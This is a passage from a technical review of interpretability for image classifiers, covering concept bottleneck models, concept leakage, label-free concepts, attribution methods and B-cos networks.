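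Successful corrections show that the head gives better answers when it receives the true concepts, but not that the unit's output represented the concept before the correction. An independently trained head has learned from true labels, so it will usually benefit from them however bad the concept predictor is, and a bad predictor leaves more room for improvement.

One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments comes close to this situation. The network was not trained to predict concepts, but during training the experiment regularly overwrote 22 of its units with true concept labels. Afterwards, correcting these units improved the network's answers. The units had also learned something about the concepts. Given one image with a concept and one without, they ranked the two correctly about 81% of the time, compared with about 94% for the bottleneck models.

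Corrections also change only the model's prediction. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the value for "swelling" may improve the diagnosis, but that doesn't mean treating the swelling would cure the patient.

In practice, people will correct a few concepts and leave the rest. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that such a correction can be harmful, in that it increases the average error, even when leakage is localised and very nearly sufficient.

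The proof uses a model with one named concept $C$ and one unnamed factor $U$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a numerical example, the quantity to predict is $Y = C + 10U$, and the concept predictor's output $\hat C$ is wrong 1% of the time. A free unit is 1 if $\hat C$ and $U$ differ and 0 if they match, and the head computes $U$ from $\hat C$ and that unit.

Suppose $C$ and $U$ are both 1, so the right answer is 11, but the model predicts $\hat C = 0$. The free unit stores a 1 because $\hat C$ and $U$ differ. The head correctly decodes $U$ as 1 and outputs 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by only 1. If a user then corrects the concept to 1, the free unit still stores a 1 for "different", so the head decodes $U$ as 0 and outputs 1, which is off by 10. Correcting every such mistake raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

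The free unit is only 0.08 of a bit short of being fully sufficient. Verghese and colleagues conclude that the harm can be arbitrarily large even if leakage is almost perfectly benign. This is correct, but replacing the 10 with 1,000 increases the harm because it makes all the numbers larger. Relative to the variance of $Y$, the added error never exceeds four times the rate of concept mistakes, a limit of 4% here.

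The proof also conflicts less with the earlier paper than it may seem to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had written that benign leakage alone can't guarantee useful corrections, which also depend on the head. The new experiments are stronger evidence against the proposed remedy. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on the birds with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. When the models had no special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average error, and the increase tended to be larger for less complete concept sets.

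Training with the true value of every concept solved that problem, and correcting all 50 now slightly reduced the error. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the model was worse at some point than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues suggest that a correction changes the concept but not the free units, so the head receives a combination it didn't encounter in training.

They therefore added a penalty for every step at which correcting one more concept increases the error. This reduced the share of correction orders with a harmful step to 51.4% and the average worst increase in the error measure from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy was about 78% with or without the penalty.

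The 51.4% share includes orders in which the increase was tiny, so it may make the problem look worse than it is. But each figure averages over all the test photographs, so a small average increase could hide large ones for individual birds. A radiologist correcting one concept for one patient would need to know how often such large increases occur.

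## How can a concept model be accurate when its concepts are wrong?

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models add a concept projection and a new classification head to a frozen backbone, and they can take their concepts from other sources when the task's own images have no concept labels. Researchers usually judge these models by their classification accuracy, which can be very high even when the concept scores have little to do with the concepts they are named after.

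### Concepts from other images

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, borrowed their concepts from other datasets. One of their models sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. These photographs have no concept labels, but a different collection has labels for eight features that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-whitish veil. For each feature, the researchers used 50 pairs of images to fit a concept activation vector $v_c$. The concept score of a new photograph is

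$$s_c(x) = \frac{a(x)\cdot v_c}{\lVert v_c \rVert^2},$$

which measures how far its activations $a(x)$ extend in that direction.

With only these eight scores, the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 94.7% of the time, against 96.3% for the original network. On a second collection of lesions, the model did so 73.6% of the time and the original network 82.1%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a model using 170 concepts from Broden was 52.0% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the original network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the performance as comparable everywhere except on CIFAR-100, but the 8.5-point gap on the second lesion collection is large for that description.

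If nobody has labelled suitable images, the concept vector can come from text. CLIP converts images and phrases into vectors in the same space, so its vector for the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder. With 527 concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 60.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils. They also built a hybrid that adds a direct route from the activations to the classes. Its accuracy reached 69.1%, recovering nearly all of the loss, but part of each prediction bypasses the concepts.

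Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) repeated this work in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They confirmed that the models largely preserve accuracy and don't need labelled concept datasets, but they couldn't confirm that people can use the concepts to edit a model's behaviour. Editing depends on the concepts meaning what their names suggest more directly than accuracy does, although the attempt may have failed for other reasons.

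### Concepts from a language model

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of concepts as well. They prompted the language model GPT-3 to list the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed phrases that were too long, too close to a class name, too close to each other, or absent from the training images according to CLIP.

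The labels also come from CLIP, which scores how well each phrase fits each training image. The concept projection learns to reproduce the pattern of these scores across the images, with extra weight on the highest-scoring images. This makes the method usable with any backbone. To keep the concepts truthful, a final filter discards units that reproduce the pattern badly. However, the filter compares the units with CLIP's scores rather than with the content of the images. If CLIP gives high "tree" scores to snowy pictures, a "tree" unit that responds to snow can pass.

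For ImageNet, the method produced a model with 4,505 concepts that was 71.95% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the original network. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, it was the first concept bottleneck model at that scale. For the bird photographs, a model with 211 concepts, built without the human annotations, was 74.31% accurate, compared with 76.70% for the original network.

Variants of this recipe are now common. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses two of the same prompts with GPT-4. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar procedure to chest X-rays, with a version of CLIP trained on medical images. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reverses the order by first extracting concepts from the backbone's activations and then having a multimodal language model name and score them. Names assigned afterwards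 can also be wrong. When Byrman et al. (2025) reproduced another model of this type in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, many of its active units seemed not to match their names.

Language models are fairly good at suggesting concept vocabularies. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), classifiers built on GPT-3's concepts did better than those built on human-written concepts with one training image per class, and were less than 1% worse on average with more. People also rated GPT-3's concepts higher in quality. But the scores a model assigns to concepts can still be wrong, even when the concepts are sensible.

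Some concepts have no correct score because a photograph can't show them. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) point out that label-free models have used "loud music", for example. They replaced CLIP with Grounding DINO, a network that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase, and dropped every concept for which it drew no box. They then checked its labels against human annotations of the bird photographs. On average, it found 97% of the images that had a concept, but 28% of the images it marked as having the concept didn't have it.

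The labeling procedure also puts class information into the labels. For each training image, Grounding DINO looks only for concepts on the list for that image's class. Suppose GPT-3 lists "black wings" for ravens but not for crows. Every photograph of a crow then gets the label "no black wings", even though crows have black wings. A projection that fits these labels well has to separate ravens from crows, so the labels themselves are a source of leakage.

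### Why random concepts can work

Suppose a backbone outputs two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the original head computes a class score of $3z_1 + z_2$. Now insert two "concepts" that are arbitrary mixtures of the activations:

$$c_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad c_2 = z_1 - z_2 .$$

Suppose a classifier computes the score $3z_1 + z_2$ from two activations, and a concept layer replaces them with the mixtures $c_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $c_2 = z_1 - z_2$. Neither mixture has any meaning, but a new head can recover both activations, because $z_1 = (c_1 + c_2)/2$ and $z_2 = (c_1 - c_2)/2$. It can get exactly the original score by computing $2c_1 + c_2$, so the classifier is as accurate as before. If somebody labels the first mixture "striped" and the second "red", the explanation will give stripes twice the weight of red, which is nonsense because neither mixture represents its label.

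The same thing happens in larger networks. Let $d$ be the number of activations and $K$ the number of concepts, each a random weighted sum of the activations. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the best linear head on these concepts approximates an original class score with weights $w$ to within an expected squared error of

$$E(K) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{K}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } K < d,$$

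where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. From $K = d$ onwards the error is zero. For a ResNet18, with its 512 averaged activations, 512 random concepts are therefore enough to reproduce every prediction.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that far fewer may be enough. Suppose the activations fill only a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$, where $z$ has $m$ entries and the columns of $U$ span the subspace. With a random matrix $P$, the concept scores are $c = Pa = PUz$. If there are at least $m$ concepts, then $PU$ has, with probability 1, a pseudo-inverse $(PU)^{\dagger}$ that undoes it:

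$$z = (PU)^{\dagger} c, \qquad \ell = W U (PU)^{\dagger} c .$$

Here $W$ contains the original head's weights and $\ell$ the logits. The terms multiplying $c$ form a single matrix, so a linear head can do this. If 512 activations filled only 40 dimensions, 40 random concepts would be enough.

The proof assumes that the original head is linear and that the concept layer doesn't destroy information, for instance by rounding. It also assumes that the activations lie exactly in a flat subspace. Real activations are at best close to such a subspace, and when $K$ is barely larger than $m$, the pseudo-inverse can greatly magnify small deviations from it.

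A second argument covers activations that lie on a curved surface. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection of $N$ points is very likely to preserve all pairwise distances to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ if the number of dimensions $K$ is on the order of $\log N/\varepsilon^2$. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the lemma that covers every point on a smooth surface. The required $K$ grows roughly in proportion to the surface's dimension and only with the logarithm of $d$, though it also depends on the surface's size and curvature. If the projection preserves distances, different activations stay different, and a sufficiently flexible head can tell them apart.

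This requires the activations to lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. There is evidence that they roughly do for common datasets, but it isn't guaranteed. Most bottleneck models also have linear heads, which aren't flexible in the required sense. Both arguments show only that a good head exists, and training might not find it, especially with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

In practice, a classifier trained on random concepts can be nearly as accurate as one trained on real concepts. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) built concepts for the bird photographs from one to five random English words each. With 512 of these, the classifier was as accurate as with 512 attributes written by GPT-3. Schmalwasser and colleagues used random directions instead of random words, on CIFAR-100 and three other datasets. As they added directions, accuracy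 approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models only when each class uses few concepts, on average five. Recovering the activations usually takes many concepts, so this should put random ones at a disadvantage. They obtained the following accuracies:

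| Concept layer | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Label-free (GPT-3 and CLIP) | 53.5% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM (GPT-3 and Grounding DINO) | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The limit works reasonably well on ImageNet, but on the birds, random directions beat the label-free concepts by 15 percentage points and came within 8 points of the unrestricted network (76.7%). The backbone used for the birds had already learned to recognise these species, so its activations probably form a tight cluster for each one, which a few directions of almost any kind can separate. VLG-CBM beats the random layer on both datasets, but some of its advantage on the birds may come from the class information in its labels.

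### Testing the concepts instead of the classes

If class accuracy can't show whether concepts are right, one has to examine the concept projection itself. Schmalwasser and colleagues define the ideal projection $\pi$ as the one that minimises the expected error

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[L(\pi(a(x)), c)\big],$$

where $P_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of the task's own images with their true concepts $c$. The definition is relative to what the layer can do. If the backbone discards all information about texture, the best possible "striped" unit is useless and still meets the definition.

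A projection can miss this ideal because it was trained on the wrong images or the wrong labels. To study both causes, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, the synthetic dataset of simple objects with known shapes, colours and textures. The backbone had been trained on images with several objects, while the new task was to sort images of a single object into 36 classes such as "red striped square".

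They built the concept projection in eight ways and gave each version two heads. The first head learned from the concept scores, as usual. The second applied the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes, so it should classify well if the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, correct rule |
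|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Very different images (such as abstract patterns) | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
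| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With the trained head, every version gets at least 99% of the classes right. With the correct rule in place of the trained head, the concepts from very different images give 21% and those from Grounding DINO give 4%, while guessing would give about 3%. The trained heads must be using different rules that work with the wrong concepts, and someone reading the concept names would not guess those rules.

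The problem also differs from leakage. One leakage measure was higher for the perfect concepts (0.56) than for concepts from very different images (0.41), so choosing the model with the lower score would mean choosing the wrong concepts.

### Concepts learned from the wrong images

The concepts from very different images were 98% accurate on the images they came from, so a test on those images would have revealed nothing. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a bound for this situation from an older result about moving a classifier to new data. If $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the expected absolute error on the borrowed images and $J_{\text{task}}$ the error on the task's images, then with high probability

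$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2} D + \Omega + \lambda .$$

$D$ measures how different the two sets of images are, $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single projection can achieve on both sets.

To estimate $D$, one trains a classifier to tell from the activations which set an image belongs to. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, then $D \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which ranges from 0 when the classifier can only guess to 2 when it is always right. The estimate requires no concept labels for the task. On Elements, it had a correlation of over 0.9 with the accuracy a projection actually lost when moved from one set of images to another. With the bird photographs and Broden, the correlation was over 0.85, but that test compared only two collections.

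The estimate is more useful for ranking datasets than as a guarantee. When the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, half of $D$ is 1, the largest possible error for a concept score between 0 and 1, so the bound excludes no possible error. Even at $\epsilon = 0.25$, the bound allows an error of 0.5. Datasets as different as ADE20k and Pascal could easily be in this range.

Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible because a striped object is striped in both sets. But even if the true labels agree, one linear layer may not be able to reproduce them in both sets.

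In the second row of the table, where every object in the borrowed images had the concept, the scores worked almost perfectly with the correct rule (99%). Yet their concept accuracy was only 70%, and their measured error on the task, 0.50, was the highest of the four versions with true labels. The direction was evidently right, since its cosine similarity with the direction learned from the task's own images was 0.97, but the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was probably wrong. An image with one striped object contains less striped texture than an image with several, so its score may never reach a cut-off that suits images with several. The error measure doesn't distinguish a wrong cut-off from a wrong direction, although a cut-off is easy to adjust with a few labelled images and a wrong direction requires new training.

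### Concepts learned from the wrong labels

Training directly on the task's images avoids this shift, but then the labels have to come from a model such as CLIP. Write $\tilde c$ for the model's label, $c$ for the true one and $\hat c$ for the projection's output. For a linear concept layer with one of the usual losses, training stops improving when the average of $(\hat c - \tilde c)\,a_k$ is zero for every activation $a_k$. For the projection to be optimal for the true labels too, the average of $(\hat c - c)\,a_k$ must be zero. The difference between the two is

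$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c)\,a_k\big],$$

so wrong labels are harmless if this is zero for every activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that random mistakes can cancel out, while systematic ones distort the concept. Their example is a model that labels every picture of water "boat".

This explains the general pattern but does not fully explain the row with random errors. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the average error is −0.25 when the concept is present and +0.25 when it is absent. For a concept in half of the images, this gives a correlation of −0.5 between the error and the concept, so the errors also correlate with any activation that tracks the concept.

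The noise does little harm because it moves the scores closer together without changing their order or which side of 0.5 they fall on. If the probability that an image has the concept is $p$, the probability of a positive label is $0.25 + 0.5p$, so 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.3. This fits the results, in which the projection agreed with the true labels 98% of the time but with the noisy ones only 75%.

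Schmalwasser and colleagues compared labelling models by the average size of the correlation between label errors and activations, where lower is better. Grounding DINO scored 0.142, CLIP 0.152 and DINOv3 0.155. The researchers call Grounding DINO the preferred choice by this criterion, although the correct rule got only 4% of classes right when applied to Grounding DINO's concepts, far fewer than with the other two models.

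The differences between the three averages are small, but a more serious flaw is that a detector that misses a concept completely can score better than one that makes a variety of smaller mistakes. If a detector never finds anything red, its error is −1 on every red image and 0 elsewhere, so its errors correlate with an activation as strongly as redness does. That correlation can be quite weak if the network spreads redness over many activations.

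Concept accuracy is no better as a guide. Grounding DINO scores 85%, far ahead of CLIP (56%) and DINOv3 (58%), but most concepts are absent from any given image because an object has only one shape, one colour and one texture. If the 36 classes are all the possible combinations, there must be at least ten concepts, and always outputting "absent" would be right at least 70% of the time on average. Grounding DINO failed to detect many of the concepts, so much of its 85% probably comes from correctly marking concepts absent.

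A low cosine similarity to the reference direction doesn't show that a concept is wrong either. The similarity was 0.02 both for the projection trained on Grounding DINO's labels and for the one trained on randomly corrupted labels, and the second projection was 98% accurate.

The correct rule is the most convincing of these tests because it checks whether the concepts can be used as their names imply. But the 4% figure shouldn't be applied to photographs, because Elements shows geometric shapes on white backgrounds and Grounding DINO learned from natural images. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the missed detections to this difference. On the birds, Grounding DINO's main fault is instead reporting concepts that aren't there. Srivastava and colleagues found that it detects 97% of concept occurrences in that setting.

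Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the first 50 bird concepts, and the label errors of all three models were significantly correlated with the activations. But with thousands of photographs, even a weak correlation can be significant, so we can learn little from this about how wrong the concepts are. The bird classifier by Selvaraj and colleagues, which got most species right and most concepts wrong, is better evidence that the problem also occurs with real photographs. Kazmierczak et al. (2026), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe CLIP-based models that predict concepts missing from the image, and try to prevent this by locating the pixels that belong to each concept.

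Checking a particular concept doesn't require labelling the whole training set. With 200 randomly chosen task images that contain the concept and 200 that don't, the estimated accuracy on each group will usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true value. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal both a unit that never detects its concept and one that detects it in every image.

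## How does the design of the classifier change what can be explained?

An explanation depends on the classifier's design and training, even when every concept has been checked against the task's own images. Two classifiers can give identical answers to every possible image and still have different explanations.

### Identical answers, different explanations

Suppose a backbone has only two activations, both equal to 1 for some photograph. If the head's weights are (2, 0) for class one and (0, 1) for class two, the logits are 2 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 73% and 27%. The second activation contributes 0 × 1 = 0 to class one's logit, so an explanation of that logit would leave it out.

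Adding (0, 5) to the weights of both classes changes them to (2, 5) and (0, 6) and raises the logits to 7 and 6. The probabilities stay at 73% and 27% because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the second activation now contributes 5 of the 7 points in class one's logit, so it looks like the main reason for the answer.

The same trick works for any image and any number of classes. If $w_k$ are the weights of class $k$ and $a$ the activations, adding a vector $v$ to the weights of every class adds $v \cdot a$ to every logit, and softmax cancels it:

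$$\frac{e^{(w_y+v)\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+v)\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{v\cdot a}\, e^{w_y\cdot a}}{e^{v\cdot a}\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot a}} = \frac{e^{w_y\cdot a}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot a}} .$$

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same for both heads.

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect on a real network. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes a class score backwards through the network and splits it among the inputs of each layer. They then measured what share of the positive contributions to a class fell on the photograph of that class. Two heads with identical predictions scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

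They constructed those two heads deliberately, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a large shift. For one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - t_k)\,a$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the targets each sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero across classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the weight vectors at its random starting value, unless a penalty shrinks it. The shift then depends on the initialisation and the penalty, not on the images.

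But even with a small shift, a map for "bighorn" might highlight a dog. If an activation's weights average roughly zero over all classes, an activation for fur that counts against "teapot" and "bus" must count in favour of other classes, perhaps including animals that aren't in the picture.

Binary cross-entropy, another loss, treats each class as a separate yes/no question. With $\sigma$ for the function that turns a single logit into a probability, it is

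$$-\sum_k \Big[ t_k \log \sigma(\ell_k) + (1-t_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(\ell_k)\big) \Big].$$

Adding 5 to every logit would now make all the wrong classes look likely, and the loss would go up. Gairola and colleagues trained new linear heads with each loss on the same frozen backbones. Most of these backbones had learned from unlabelled images (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO are methods for doing this). The grid scores for ResNet-50 networks were:

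| Training of the backbone | Ordinary network with LRP: cross-entropy | Ordinary network with LRP: binary | B-cos network: cross-entropy | B-cos network: binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% | 48% | 81% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 43% | 71% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 43% | 80% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | – | – |

B-cos networks, described below, produce their own attribution maps, so the loss matters even for explanations built into the design. Other attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients and LIME also improved. For vision transformers, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points, while accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient improved consistently only on B-cos networks. Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the head is trained affects the explanations more than how the backbone is trained, although the head contains less than 10% of the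 parameters.

### Is a map on the right object more faithful?

We can't use the grid score to determine which explanation is faithful. In the example with two activations, both sets of contributions describe their own logits exactly, adding up to 2 + 0 = 2 for the first head and 2 + 5 = 7 for the second. If a dog's fur raises the logit for "bighorn", a faithful map of that logit has to highlight the dog, and it will lose points for that. Scores based on a box around the object have the same flaw, because a perfect map of a classifier that relies on a hospital tag would score badly.

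Heads trained with different losses also make different predictions, so some of the improvement may come from a classifier that relies more on the object. That is good, but it doesn't make the explanation more faithful. Gairola and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring faithfulness, in which they deleted the pixels that the map ranked as least important. The predictions usually changed less when the head was trained with binary cross-entropy. This suggests that those pixels did matter less, but the comparison is again between two classifiers.

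There is a simpler way to remove the ambiguity, which is to explain why the network prefers one class to another. In the example,

$$\ell_1 - \ell_2 = (w_1 - w_2)\cdot a = 2a_1 - a_2 ,$$

and this is true of both heads. The first activation contributes +2 and the second −1. So the second activation counts *against* class one, which neither of the separate explanations of its logit revealed.

Explaining the probability works too. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove that the shift can change the gradients of the logits but never those of the probabilities. One can rewrite their formula for the effect of an input or activation $x$ on the probability $p_y$ as

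$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial x} = p_y \sum_k p_k \left( \frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial x} \right),$$

which is an average of logit differences that gives likely rivals more weight. The drawback is that the gradient almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain, because the rivals then have almost no probability. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they think logits may work better for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

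Differences between logits don't vanish, but using them requires choosing a class to compare against. A coffee table may favor "bedroom" over "bathroom" but "living room" over "bedroom", and a scene classifier with 365 classes allows 364 such comparisons for every answer. Comparing each class with the average of all classes gives a single explanation that doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit, but most of the classes in the average are irrelevant to the picture. None of these options determines what the activations represent, since different backbones can produce the same logits from different activations.

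### Removing part of a picture

Many explanation methods remove part of the input and record how the output changes. With text, one can delete a word. A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so people usually fill the unwanted region with black or grey and hope the network treats it as missing.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that this assumption is often wrong. They blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran them through a ResNet-50. The model began to predict "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "carton", labels that reasonably describe a picture full of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Jain and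 colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

With vision transformers, researchers can avoid the black squares. These networks cut the image into patches and convert each one into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Their layers then combine information from all the tokens and can handle any number of them, so researchers can leave out the tokens of unwanted patches. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested this way usually gave the same class even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the class changed, it tended to be a related one.

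Jain and colleagues also measured how the colour used to fill removed regions affects LIME, a popular attribution method. LIME creates many versions of an image with random regions removed, records the network's output for each, and fits a linear formula whose weights estimate how important each region is. They tried eight fill colours and compared the regions that came out as most important. For the ResNet, explanations made with two different colours agreed hardly more than two random explanations would. For the transformer, LIME gave the same result every time, but this proves little because regions were removed by dropping their tokens, which involves no fill colour.

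Their other test is more informative. They removed the regions that LIME ranked highest and checked how quickly the answer changed. For the ResNet, it changed about equally fast whether the ranking came from the ResNet itself, another ResNet, the transformer or a random number generator. For the transformer, the answer changed fastest with its own ranking, followed by that of a second transformer of the same design, and the random and ResNet rankings had little effect. So LIME found regions that mattered to the transformer. It may have found some for the ResNet too, but the black squares did so much damage that the test couldn't detect them.

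Retraining the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out largely solved the problem. However, the explanation then applies to the retrained network, which may not work the same way as a network already in use.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) later found, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, that much lighter training is enough to help. They trained existing networks a little further with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. For each test image, they then deleted the patch whose removal did the most damage. This lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 34 percentage points before the extra training and by 23 after it. Accuracy on complete images rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. Confidence in the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and retrained networks, compared with 0.133 between the ResNet and a network of a different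 design, so the retrained network is similar to the original but not the same classifier.

### Activations below zero

Other methods depend on the architecture because of their mathematics. CRAFT discovers concepts by factorising a table of activations and, like the earlier method ICE, allows no negative entries. This makes interpretation easier, because each activation is then a sum of concepts that are present to some degree and never cancel each other out.

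Non-negative matrix factorization works for a typical convolutional network because its layers end in a ReLU, so their outputs are never negative. The blocks of a standard vision transformer don't end in a ReLU. Each block adds positive and negative numbers to the tokens, so almost any entry can become negative. If a token has the activations (2, −3), the closest that a sum of non-negative concepts can get is (2, 0), which loses the information in the second entry. The usual software returns an error if the input contains negative values.

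Adding 3 to every entry would remove the negative value in (2, −3), but the concepts would then depend on the constant. Splitting each activation into a positive and a negative part would turn (2, −3) into (2, 0, 0, 3). This preserves all the information, but the factorisation then treats the two parts of an activation as unrelated, so a direction that runs from "dark" through zero to "bright" becomes two separate concepts. Both fixes make the method run, but neither shows that the transformer stores concepts in a form where they only add together and never cancel.

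### Depth, width and bias terms

Smaller design choices matter as well. Hesse and colleagues compared these choices using a score for attribution maps. They divided an image into 16 patches, deleted one at a time, and recorded how much the logit of the correct class dropped. The score is the rank correlation between these drops and the contributions the map assigns to the patches, so a perfect map scores 1 and a random map would score 0. All the networks had received the extra training with blanked-out patches.

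The best general-purpose attribution method reached only 0.25 on a ResNet-50. Other designs compared with it as follows (the accuracies are for complete images after the extra training):

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Scores of attribution maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | up to 0.25 |
| ResNet-152 (deeper) | 78.8% | lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | lower for almost all methods |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 82.7% | lower |
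| VGG-16 (an older design) | 72.1% | higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or bias terms | 73.3% | higher for almost all methods |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.8% | much higher |
| BagNet-33 | 68.4% | 0.797 |

Bias terms are constants that a layer adds regardless of the input. If a unit outputs 3 and 2 of that comes from its bias, only 1 comes from the image, so a method that distributes all 3 among the pixels attributes 2 to them that came from the bias. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also adds constants. Removing it improved the scores, and removing the remaining bias terms improved most of them further.

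The more accurate networks generally had less accurate maps, which Hesse and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But the table also shows that the loss of network accuracy that comes with more accurate maps varies a lot. The B-cos network is only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, while BagNet is more than eight points less accurate.

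The score itself is biased towards some designs. BagNet classifies small windows of the image separately and adds up the results, so deleting a patch removes little more than that patch's own contribution. If a network can recognise a bird from either its head or its tail, deleting one of them changes nothing, and a map that credits both will look wrong. Transformers may do badly partly for this reason, since missing patches affect them less. This also explains how a design can be good for LIME and bad for most of the methods in this comparison.

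The softmax shift affects the score too. Deleting the second activation in the opening example leaves the logit of class one at 2 for the first head but lowers it from 7 to 2 for the second, while the probability of class one rises from 73% to 88% for both. Hesse and colleagues also found that maps of probabilities scored worse than maps of logits. Their score measures the drop in a logit, so a map of anything else would be expected to do worse, and the result does not contradict Lerma and Lucas.

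### Networks whose contributions add up

If ordinary layers are hard to explain, one can replace them with layers that make the bookkeeping exact. A unit in an ordinary network computes a weighted sum of its inputs $x$, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. A unit in a B-cos network has no bias, and its weight vector $\hat w$ always has length 1. It computes

$$u(x) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,\big|\cos(x, \hat w)\big|^{B-1},$$

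where the cosine measures how well the input lines up with the weights and $B$ sets how strictly the unit demands this. With $B = 2$ and the input (3, 4), a unit with the weights (1, 0) outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A unit with the weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in exactly the same direction as the input, outputs 5 × 1 = 5. To get a high output, training has to turn the weights towards the patterns that the unit should detect, and this makes the weights look more like those patterns.

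For any particular image, the cosine is just a number, so the unit multiplies its input by fixed weights, (0.6, 0) for the first unit above. A stack of such layers is a product of matrices, and the logits are

$$\ell = \tilde W(x)\, x .$$

Each logit in a B-cos network is an exact sum of pixel contributions. An ordinary ReLU network without biases has the same property. The advantage of B-cos networks is that their contributions tend to form clear pictures of the object.

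Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, extend this from pixels to concepts. They insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a B-cos network, so that the later layers receive only what the autoencoder rebuilds from its concepts. If $U_k(p)$ is the activation of concept $k$ at position $p$, then

$$\ell_y = \sum_k \underbrace{\sum_p \tilde W_{y,k,p}(U)\, U_k(p)}_{\text{contribution of concept } k} .$$

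Each concept activation is in turn an exact sum of pixel contributions. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". A wheel concept appears in the explanations of several vehicles. Concept activations are never negative, but the directions the autoencoder assigns to them can have negative entries, so the method also works for vision transformers.

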